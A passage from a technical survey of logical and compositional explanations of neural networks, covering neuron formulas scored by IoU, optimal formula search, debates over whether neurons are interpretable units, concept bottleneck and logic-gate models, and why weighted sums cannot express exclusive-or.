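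These edits are better evidence than an IoU because the formulas suggested them in advance and the predictions changed as expected. But they are a few selected cases, and an igloo in a corridor affects many neurons besides the one it was meant for. Adding blue water also changed the predictions of several networks with different architectures, which suggests they had all learned the same bias from the training pictures. The igloo did not work across networks, so that association was probably peculiar to the network being studied. If the pasted object was too small, the prediction did not change. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof of what causes a decision, or the lack of a formula as proof that a network ignores a concept.

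### Searching for the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. Consider another row of pixels, in which a neuron fires at pixels 1 to 3:

| Formula | Pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1–2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| triangle | 1–3, 8–10 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| striped | 1–7 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| striped AND triangle | 1–3 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

A search that keeps only one candidate starts from red, and no concept it can add to red improves the score. It therefore returns red, even though the neuron matches striped triangles perfectly. Keeping two candidates would be enough here, but with a thousand concepts the right starting point might rank much lower.

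There are too many possible formulas to check them all. With Broden's 1,198 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts and about 10^35 of up to ten. The computer has to compare each formula with the neuron across all the pictures. An ordinary beam search scores only about 54,000 formulas per neuron.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first released in November 2025) presents an algorithm that searches the whole space of formulas without scoring every one. For each unfinished formula, the algorithm estimates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of it could reach. It discards the formula if the upper estimate is below a score that another formula is sure to reach. The upper estimate is never too low, so the algorithm cannot discard the best formula.

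To get these estimates with little computation, the algorithm separates pixels with exactly one concept label from pixels with several. For pixels with one label, simple counts give the exact effect of a connective. For example, AND removes all of them, since none has two concepts. For pixels with several labels, counts give only a range. Suppose a neuron fires at four such pixels, and one concept covers three of them while another covers two. Joining the concepts with OR then captures at least three of the pixels and at most four. The algorithm compares formulas pixel by pixel only when these ranges are not enough to compare them.

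With Broden, this took about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than the original beam search. Beam searches that use similar estimates take about two minutes but give no guarantee. The guarantee covers only formulas that use each concept once and add concepts one at a time, so it excludes "striped or triangular but not both", which must use each concept twice.

La Rosa and Gilpin could then check how often beam search had missed the best formula. They compared the two searches on networks from earlier studies, using the Broden dataset, where concept labels often overlap. The IoU columns are averages over the neurons for which the two searches gave different formulas.

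| Network | Beam search missed the best formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The differences in IoU are tiny, so beam search is good at finding a high score, but it is less reliable at finding the right concepts. In about three quarters or more of these cases, the better formula also used different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT, as in the example of the striped triangle. The figure for DenseNet161 looks worst but may matter least, because La Rosa and Gilpin regard a neuron with an IoU under 0.04 as uninterpretable, and the DenseNet161 neurons in these cases average almost exactly 0.04.

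Some pairs of formulas had identical scores but different meanings. For one neuron, beam search returned (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room, while the optimal search returned (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so nobody has tested whether the neuron ignores ball pits there, as the first formula seems to suggest. Similarly, the earlier water formulas with NOT blue at the end and in the middle both score 0.60 because no pixel in the row shows a blue river.

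### Weaker activations and larger vocabularies

A threshold at the top 0.5% excludes nearly all of a neuron's activations. Later methods divide the activations into several ranges, often five, and find a formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports an average IoU for a scene network of 0.219 in the lowest range and 0.070 in the highest. In the lowest range, the search often settles on the same default formula for many neurons, built around a common concept such as "building". Such concepts and weak activations both cover many pixels, so they overlap without having much to do with each other. The higher IoU therefore doesn't mean that weak activations are easier to explain, and IoU is comparable only between formulas for the same range.

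The main purpose of that work was to remove the need for hand-labelled pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin had an open-vocabulary segmentation model draw the concept masks, then ran the usual search on them. Such a model is a neural network that marks whatever a user names, without being limited to fixed categories. For the scene network, the average IoU in the highest range was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human labels. The formulas changed more than the scores, and the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts in that range. Some differences were only in wording, such as "CD player" and "video player", but in other cases the concepts were different.

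The method is more useful where no suitable labels exist. When La Rosa and Gilpin used the labelled scene pictures to explain a network that classifies bird species, the formulas included "pool table" and "car", which have no role in recognising birds. The open vocabulary let them use species, colours and body parts instead. In a study, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in a formula were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average was 4.30 for the open vocabulary and 1.51 for the scene labels. These ratings measure only plausibility, since a formula about feathers will look sensible for a bird classifier whether or not the neuron responds to feathers.

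A user can also add concepts after seeing the results. One neuron had a formula with words like "trade name" and "brand name", but the pictures it responded to mostly showed shops. After the user added "shop window" and similar concepts, the search selected them and the IoU rose. The search rejects any suggestion that fits worse than the existing concepts. But a user who keeps adding concepts will eventually find some that fit slightly better by chance, so the new formula needs testing on pictures the search didn't use.

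### Labels from a class hierarchy

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) object that any method that takes its labels from a language model or a vision-language model adds a second neural network, which is as hard to inspect as the first. They instead use concept induction, which finds labels by logical deduction from a fixed body of knowledge. The deduction uses description logic, a family of logics for defining classes of things and the relations between them.

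*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each of 64 neurons in a late layer, the researchers collected the pictures that raised the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that left it at 20% or less. The rest of the method needs only a list of the objects in each picture, with no masks. A program matches these objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes taken from Wikipedia, then looks for a class, or an AND of classes, that includes the high-activation pictures and excludes the low-activation ones. If the hierarchy contains a class for sports fields, that one class can replace the long OR that unit 106 needed with Broden's flat list.

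The program ranks labels by coverage, the share of pictures that a label correctly sorts into those that activate the neuron and those that do not. Coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron, but this was almost no evidence that the labels were right. If 10 pictures activate a neuron and 990 do not, a label that fits no picture has a coverage of 0.99. Dalal and colleagues therefore searched Google Images for each label and ran the new pictures through the network. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron strongly.

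Only 20 labels passed. The label plank AND casserole had a coverage of 0.998, yet under 4% of the new pictures activated its neuron. For "crosswalk", 89% of the new crosswalk pictures activated the neuron strongly, against 29% of pictures found with other labels. "Central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, passed because 96% of its new pictures activated the neuron, but 85% of the other pictures did too. A further test on held-out pictures found significantly higher activations for the right label in 19 of the 20 cases, all except "building". The labels therefore usually name something that activates the neuron, but many give little indication of what else activates it. Such labels would get a lower IoU, because activated pixels outside the concept reduce the score.

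Objects may also be the wrong concepts for describing neurons in some layers. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (November 2026) instead used measured properties such as edges and texture to describe neurons in networks trained on pictures of crops. They tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a visual property on held-out pictures and could validate 27.4% of them. The average validation rate was 40.2% at middle layers and 12.0% at deep ones. This fits the common view that earlier layers respond to simple patterns and later ones to objects.

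### Whether a neuron is the right unit

A formula for a neuron is useful only if a person could describe what the neuron responds to. For several years, many researchers doubted that neurons meet this condition. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. Its best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the overlap of directions that lets a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so a formula for one neuron would list fragments of those concepts. This view was a main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

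*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged this account of superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples of superposition but now thinks researchers misread them. The most striking evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer seemed to early researchers to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, using the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If superposition were simply the result of having too few neurons, it should have remained, because the network was no larger.

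For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that look mixed began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things. One first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on which activations are weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one thing. Mu and Andreas also had to decide what counts as one thing, and they counted vertical rails as one.

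In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports explaining strong activations first. They also had AI agents describe each neuron in ordinary language. A second model could use the description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The task was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text. They found that most neurons have a single dominant role but some are polysemantic.

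*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies that such results depend on the texts used for the test. This applies to every formula in this section, since each describes a neuron only on its probe dataset, whereas a safety researcher would most like to know what the neuron does on inputs that nobody thought to include.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) defends neurons by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the word "John" to the output. A formula for its firing would be something like password cracking OR Gospels, and a reader would call the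 neuron polysemantic. An automatic description of when it fires did not mention John either. Compositional explanations and concept induction are based only on firing, so they can miss a simple function like this even when the formula is accurate.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So for a concept with good examples, a fitted direction is still the better detector, as it was in the comparison with sparse autoencoders.

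Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons also give as sparse a description of its computations as a sparse autoencoder's latents do, without the need to train an autoencoder. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in that stream, where there is more need to compress them, but not in the neurons, where the resulting noise would do too much damage. If this conjecture is right, single neurons would be sensible things to describe, while concepts in the residual stream would need to be described as directions.

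Nearly all this evidence comes from language models, but most of the formulas above describe image classifiers. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is the closest link between the two, and suggests that the share of mixed neurons depends partly on the architecture. The 31% share that Mu and Andreas found in one layer of one ResNet18 may therefore not hold for other image networks.

Even if most neurons are readable, a prediction involves a large number of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needs per token (a word or part of one) to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grows about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make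 a model get one fact wrong, though these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Even with an accurate formula for every neuron, explaining a single output would still require combining many formulas.

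## Formulas that describe how concepts lead to a class

One way to avoid combining the formulas of many neurons is to build a network that first computes named concepts and then derives the class from them. A formula then only has to describe the step from concepts to class.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts from the picture and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. It still has the form h(g(x)), but each number that g produces stands for one named concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to turn an ordinary network into one by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and penalising each unit during training when its output differs from the concept's label. Only the training pictures need concept labels.

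They tried this on two tasks. The first was to recognise 200 bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The second was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs.

They also compared three ways of training. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, h learns to predict the class from the true labels, and the two parts meet only afterwards. In sequential training, h learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

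class error + λ × concept error

so a small λ lets the concept units drift away from their labels where that improves the class prediction. On the birds, the error rate was 24% with independent or sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, all three kinds of bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network.

The bottleneck units also predicted concepts more accurately than linear classifiers fitted afterwards to an ordinary network's activations, as in TCAV. The bottleneck units misclassified about 3% of the bird attributes, and the linear classifiers misclassified about 9%.

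A user can overwrite a concept's value and see how the prediction changes. In the x-ray model, replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Such an edit shows exactly how h uses a concept, while the slope in TCAV predicts only the effect of a tiny step. The edit does not show that the unit represents the concept it is labeled with. When λ was too small, supplying the true values made the x-ray predictions slightly worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the picture.

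Concept labels are expensive, so some later versions don't use them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a version where a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a vision-language model, scores each picture for them. The scores are only as reliable as CLIP, which may give a high score to a concept that is not in the picture.

### What the weights leave out

For the birds, h is a single linear layer. The score of class k is

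score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁₂c₁₁₂

where c₁ to c₁₁₂ are the concept values, and the weights serve as the explanation. A layer for "striped triangle" might compute this, with invented numbers:

score = 4 × striped + 4 × triangle + 0 × red − 6

The weights show that stripes and shape matter equally and colour not at all. The score is positive only if both concepts are near 1, so the layer in effect computes AND. If the constant were −2 instead of −6, either concept would be enough, and the layer would compute OR with the same three weights. A reader who sees only a ranked list of weights cannot tell these two cases apart.

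The number of weights is also a problem. With 112 concepts and 200 species, the bird model has 22,400, and many later models force most weights to zero for this reason. Other bottlenecks have no single weight linking each concept to each class. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as h. A linear layer was about as accurate, but correcting the concepts helped less with it, and they could not explain why.

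### Reading a formula from a table of examples

A formula can describe h even when h has hidden layers. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that take concept values between 0 and 1 as inputs and are trained to rely on only a few of them. Barbiero and colleagues designed a Logic Explained Network that starts with an "entropy-based" layer and gave the shortest formulas in most tests.

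This layer makes the concepts compete. For each concept j, it adds up the absolute values of the weights that leave the concept, which gives a total γⱼ. It turns the totals into shares that add up to 1 and divides each share by the largest, which works out as

αⱼ = exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ) / τ)

where γₘₐₓ is the largest total and τ is a constant that the analyst sets. The layer multiplies each concept's value by its α before passing it on. Training also penalises the entropy of the shares, which is lowest when one concept takes everything. Each class has its own entropy-based layer, so different classes can use different concepts.

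Suppose τ = 1 and the totals are 3.0 for striped, 2.9 for triangle and 0.4 for red. The α values are then 1, 0.90 and 0.07. The formula may use only concepts with an α of at least 0.5, so it excludes red. The network still receives 7% of red's value, which is one small way the formula and the network can differ.

The following table gives an invented example in which the class contains objects that are striped or triangular but not both. The analyst runs eight examples through the network and rounds the values of the two remaining concepts and the output to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

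| Example | striped | triangle | Network's output | Rounded concepts | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | striped, NOT triangle | yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | striped, NOT triangle | yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 | striped, NOT triangle | yes |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | NOT striped, triangle | yes |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | NOT striped, triangle | yes |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 | striped, triangle | yes |
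| 7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.07 | striped, triangle | no |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | NOT striped, NOT triangle | no |

Each "yes" row becomes an AND of its literals. Merging the duplicates leaves three candidates, which the method ranks by how many of the "yes" examples they cover:

1. striped AND NOT triangle (three examples)
2. NOT striped AND triangle (two examples)
3. striped AND triangle (one example)

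The method joins the candidates with OR in this order for as long as the formula's accuracy on separate validation examples improves. Suppose there are ten of these: three objects that are only striped, three that are only triangular, two that are both and two that are neither. The first candidate alone classifies seven correctly. Adding the second raises this to ten, and adding the third would lower it to eight, so the method stops at

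(striped AND NOT triangle) OR (NOT striped AND triangle)

The validation step removed a row that came from a borderline case. Examples 6 and 7 are identical after rounding, but the network gives them opposite outputs because it uses the unrounded stripe values, 0.55 and 0.90. The formula outputs "no" for both, so it agrees with the network on seven of the eight examples. This fidelity of 87.5% is the highest that any formula over the rounded concepts could reach on this table.

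Rounding concept scores to true or false loses more information in some networks than in others. The unrounded scores can carry more than the strength of a concept, since *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that they may also encode information about the class. A formula over true-or-false predicates cannot show that a network uses this class information.

Ciravegna and colleagues describe two other ways to keep formulas short. In a ψ network, they limit each neuron to a few inputs, extract a formula from every neuron and combine the formulas. In a μ network, they discard weak concepts at the input but leave the hidden layers unrestricted. They can also train a network to produce a formula that is only necessary or only sufficient for the class, although they aimed for both in all their supervised experiments. Both groups call their formulas first-order logic because they hold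 for every input, but none of the formulas relates one object to another, as "the wheel is below the door" would.

### Comparison with trees and rule lists

Both groups used the same four tasks. The first is to predict from 90 features whether a patient in intensive care will survive, using a database of 32,536 patients. The second is to decide from 82 indices, such as freedom of expression, whether a country is an electoral democracy. The third is to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, with the ten digits as concepts. The fourth is to recognise the birds in CUB from 108 attributes.

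The comparison methods were decision trees and Bayesian rule lists. Bayesian rule lists first collect frequent combinations of concepts, then choose an ordered list of rules from them. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages, and length is the number of literals.

| Task | Measure | Entropy network | μ network | ψ network | Decision tree | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | accuracy | 79.1 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 76.4 |
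| | fidelity | 79.1 | 88.4 | 51.6 | 100 | 100 |
| | length | 3.5 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| Democracy | accuracy | 94.5 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| | fidelity | 90.9 | 94.7 | 69.7 | 100 | 100 |
| | length | 3.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 30.2 | 145.7 |
| Even or odd | accuracy | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| | fidelity | 99.6 | 99.8 | 65.7 | 100 | 100 |
| | length | 50.0 | 80.5 | 96.9 | 47.5 | 1,352 |
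| Birds | accuracy | 93.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 81.6 | 90.8 |
| | fidelity | 99.9 | 95.2 | 77.3 | 100 | 100 |
| | length | 3.7 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 45.9 | 8.9 |

The entropy network is about as accurate as an ordinary neural network, which scored 77.8%, 94.5%, 99.7% and 93.1%. Barbiero and colleagues limited the depth of the trees to keep their rules short, but the entropy network's formulas are still far shorter on every task except the digits, where they are slightly longer. The limit may also have made the trees less accurate.

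The table gives the accuracy of the network, not of the formulas extracted from it. Barbiero and colleagues scored the formulas as classifiers using the F1 score, which rewards finding the members of a class without including others. The rule lists did slightly better than the entropy network's formulas on all four tasks, for example 70.6 against 66.9 on intensive care. For someone who would use the formula in place of the network, the entropy network's formulas are therefore shorter and faster to produce than rule lists, but not more accurate. The speed matters when there are many classes. On the bird task, the rule list took about three days and the entropy network took three minutes.

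Ciravegna and colleagues report fidelity below 100% for formulas from a network of this kind, especially the ψ network, which contradicts their statement that the formulas "will perfectly match the classifier predictions". A tree or a rule list reaches 100% because it predicts by applying its rules.

The intensive care formulas show what a fidelity of 79% can look like. Barbiero and colleagues obtained one formula for each outcome:

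recovers: NOT liver disease AND NOT stroke AND NOT malignancy

dies: malignancy OR (high age AND NOT normal first-day fluids)

The method builds each class's formula separately, so a patient can satisfy both formulas or neither. An old patient with abnormal fluids and none of the three illnesses satisfies both, while a young stroke patient without a malignancy satisfies neither.

The formulas also change when the training data change. Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the same concepts reappeared across five training runs on different parts of the data. The entropy network's consistency was 100% for the digits but only 29% for intensive care and 36% for the birds. Decision trees were less consistent on the birds, at 21%. The network's accuracy hardly varied between runs, so many different sets of concepts must support nearly the same predictions. A doctor should therefore not infer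 much from the absence of one illness from a formula.

The bird formulas are short partly because the researchers in all these studies gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels. They did this by majority vote because the labels in CUB are noisy. Each species therefore has a single row in the table of true labels, and its formula only has to separate that row from 199 others. The formula for the yellow-headed blackbird, yellow forehead AND black primary colour, sounds like a description of the bird, but the one for the rhinoceros auklet, medium size AND buff legs, would misidentify birds outside this dataset.

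Length depends on the form of the formula as well. The entropy network's formula for "even" has 50 literals because it consists of five ANDs, each of which affirms one even digit and denies the other nine. One μ network produced a formula with five literals:

NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine

The two formulas agree on every picture that shows exactly one digit.

### Soft logic gates

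All these formulas come from a network that does ordinary arithmetic. Another approach is to build logical operations into the network and train them. Training needs slopes, which true-or-false functions lack, so researchers use soft logic gates. These are algebraic formulas that accept values between 0 and 1 and match the truth table when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) gives the simplest case, which replaces AND with the product of its inputs.

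| Gate | Soft version | Value for a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.72 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.98 |
| a XOR b (one but not both) | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 |
| a IMPLIES b (NOT a OR b) | 1 − a + ab | 0.82 |

The choice of gate has to be soft as well. A truth table for two inputs has four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which a unit computes all 16 and outputs their weighted average:

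output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

Training adjusts the weights p₁ to p₁₆, which are positive and add up to 1. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, so the network becomes a logic circuit.

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) places a layer of such units between the concepts and the class. Each unit receives a random pair of concepts, because learning which concepts to pair worked no better. A linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the units' outputs. For "cat", the largest weights might go to furry AND whiskers and to mammal IMPLIES four-limbed.

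Each of their units outputs the largest of its 16 weighted gate values, whereas the usual units output the sum. Suppose a unit gives AND a weight of 0.6 and XOR a weight of 0.4. For a picture with inputs a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the weighted values are 0.43 for AND and 0.10 for XOR, so AND determines the output. For a picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, they are 0.05 and 0.33, so XOR does. Describing this unit only as "a AND b" would wrongly suggest an output near zero for the second picture. To describe a class, Vemuri and colleagues therefore run all its pictures through the model and average which gates determine the outputs.

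They compared the model with other bottlenecks on CUB, AwA2 (animal photographs) and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes). The figures are validation accuracies in per cent.

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bottleneck | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Bottleneck with concepts set to 0 or 1 | 63.6 | 83.0 | 47.4 |
| Bottleneck with a small neural network as h | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
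| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| LogicCBM, 8 simplest gates | 63.3 | 86.4 | 59.5 |

The logic layer improves on the linear bottleneck by 6 points on CUB and 13 on CIFAR-100, but by only about 1 on AwA2. On SUN, a dataset of several hundred kinds of scene, both scored about 85%. The second row shows that rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 lowered the bottleneck's score by 12 points on CUB, so any method that rounds risks losing accuracy. The last row shows that the logic layer's gain depends on the less familiar gates. The model fell below the linear bottleneck on CUB and AwA2 when it had only the eight simplest gates, which include AND, OR and the negation of a single concept but not XOR or IMPLIES.

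Vemuri and colleagues call the whole weighted sum for a class a logic formula, but it is a list of small formulas, each with a score. Like any linear layer, it shows which combinations of concepts count in favour of a class but not which of them are enough. In tests with invented classes, such as pictures with a sphere or a cone but not both, the model recovered the exact rule every time. But in those tests the output of a logic unit directly gave the class, with no weighted sum after it.

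A November 2026 comparison casts doubt on the accuracy gain. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested several versions of h on birds, scenes and skin lesions, using both true and predicted concepts. An ordinary linear classifier beat the LogicCBM version in all six settings, by 4 to 8 points of F1. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez were promoting their own rival method, which also beat LogicCBM in every setting, but the linear classifier wasn't theirs.

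The two studies may both be right, because they trained the models differently. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained h on fixed concepts, while Vemuri and colleagues trained the concepts and the logic together. In joint training, the logic layer may help partly by changing what the concept units learn. One result from Vemuri and colleagues is consistent with this. They attached a logic layer beside the linear layer of an existing bottleneck and trained the model further, so the concept units could learn from both layers, and accuracy on CUB rose from 75.2% to 79.2%.

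Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also studied where rule learners in general get their accuracy. On tabular data, they generated rules at random and learned only the weights. This was more accurate than every published trainable rule learner they tested. The result fits the finding that random pairs of concepts work as well as learned ones in a LogicCBM. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the weighted sum, which a reader can't understand as a formula.

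### The model's own formula or an imitation

Formulas relate to models in different ways, and this relationship matters more than a formula's wording. In a decision tree, the formula is the computation, so it describes exactly how the tree combines concepts. A LogicCBM computes the complete weighted sum of gates, so a list of the five heaviest units is only a summary. The formula from an entropy network summarises the behaviour of h on a set of examples. It uses only concepts with large weights in the network, but h may combine them differently. None of these formulas explains how g recognised the stripes.

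Other formulas come from a second model that imitates the first. Ciravegna and colleagues trained their networks to copy a separate classifier on the intensive care data, and the best copy matched it on 80% of cases. A formula read from the copy adds its own rounding errors. A more serious problem is that the original might not use these concepts at all, which is also the objection to ProPublica's simple model of COMPAS. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) transfers what a neural network has learned to a network of logic gates. Once each gate is fixed, the circuit describes the new network exactly but only imitates the old one. If the circuit is accurate enough, this is a good reason to use it for the decisions instead of the old network.

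*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) has the loosest connection between the formula and the network's decision. In its system, FLUENT, experts write the rules for each class, one network predicts the class, and a separately trained network predicts the concepts. FLUENT then ranks the experts' rules by how well the predicted concepts support them, allowing for the networks' usual errors. The chosen rule can give a doctor a sound reason, in familiar terms, to accept the label, even if the first network relied on something else to predict it.

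## What each language can and cannot express

An explanation can fail because its form cannot express what the network computes. What a numerical explanation can express depends on the kind of numbers it uses.

| Kind of number | Computed from | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| weighted sum over concepts | the concept values of one picture | a score for the class |
| position along a concept direction | the activations of one picture | how strongly the concept is present |
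| TCAV score | the slopes at all pictures of a class | how often a small step towards the concept raises the class output |

People loosely call all of these methods linear, but a proof about one of them may not hold for another.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum becomes a true-or-false rule once it has a threshold. Let a be 1 if the object is striped and 0 if not, and let b do the same for triangles. The rule is then

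w₁a + w₂b > t

A function is a linear threshold function if some choice of weights and threshold reproduces it exactly. AND is one because a + b > 1.5 holds only when both concepts are present. OR is another because a + b > 0.5 holds when at least one is present.

Exclusive-or, the "striped or triangular but not both" of the earlier examples, is not. Suppose some weights and threshold did reproduce it. The four possible objects would then impose four inequalities:

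| Object | In the class? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no | 0 ≤ t |
| striped only | yes | w₁ > t |
| triangle only | yes | w₂ > t |
| both | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last row. No weights work, however much data the analyst has, because stripes count in favour of this class when there is no triangle and against it when there is one, but the weight on stripes has the same sign for every picture.

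*Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) gives the general test. A Boolean function fails to be a linear threshold function exactly when some group of cases it accepts contains each concept the same number of times as an equally large group it rejects, with repeated cases allowed. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) describes a medical example. Symptoms A and B together are enough for a diagnosis, and so are C and D, but mixed pairs such as A and C are not. A patient with A and B and a patient with C and D have each symptom once between them, as do a patient with A and C and a patient with B and D. Any weighted sum gives both pairs of patients the same total, so it cannot accept both patients in the first pair and reject both in the second. The formula (A AND B) OR (C AND D) expresses the rule with four literals.

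The share of functions that a weighted sum can express falls quickly as the number of concepts grows. The counts of expressible functions come from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

| Concepts | True-or-false functions | Linear threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
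| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

With two concepts, the only exceptions are exclusive-or and its negation. For larger numbers, mathematicians had been trying to pin down the count since the 1960s. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proved that for n concepts it approaches

2 × (number of ways to choose n items from 2ⁿ − 1)

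Specifying one linear threshold function of n attributes therefore takes at most about n² bits, while specifying an arbitrary Boolean function takes 2ⁿ bits. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 attributes, so a linear threshold function takes at most about 12,500 bits and an arbitrary function takes 2¹¹², a 34-digit number.

These shares understate how well weighted sums work in practice. Nearly all of the four billion functions of five concepts are arbitrary truth tables that nobody would use to define a class. The linear classifier did well in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's tests, which suggests that real classes are closer to linear.

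An analyst can also add products of concepts to the weighted sum. For example, the rule a + b − 2ab > 0.5 reproduces exclusive-or. But some rules need long products. The exclusive-or of n concepts holds when an odd number of them are present, and *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites the result that it has "threshold degree" n. A weighted sum for the exclusive-or of ten concepts would therefore need a term that multiplies all ten, and few readers could interpret that term's weight.

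### TCAV scores

A TCAV score has a further limit, because it depends only on slopes. Suppose a layer has just two units, whose activations are the values a and b above, so the concept directions are the two axes. Suppose also that the head computes one of these outputs and puts the picture in the class when the output is positive:

| Head | Class | Slope for striped | Slope for triangle | TCAV scores |
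|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − 1.5 | striped AND triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| a + b − 0.5 | striped OR triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

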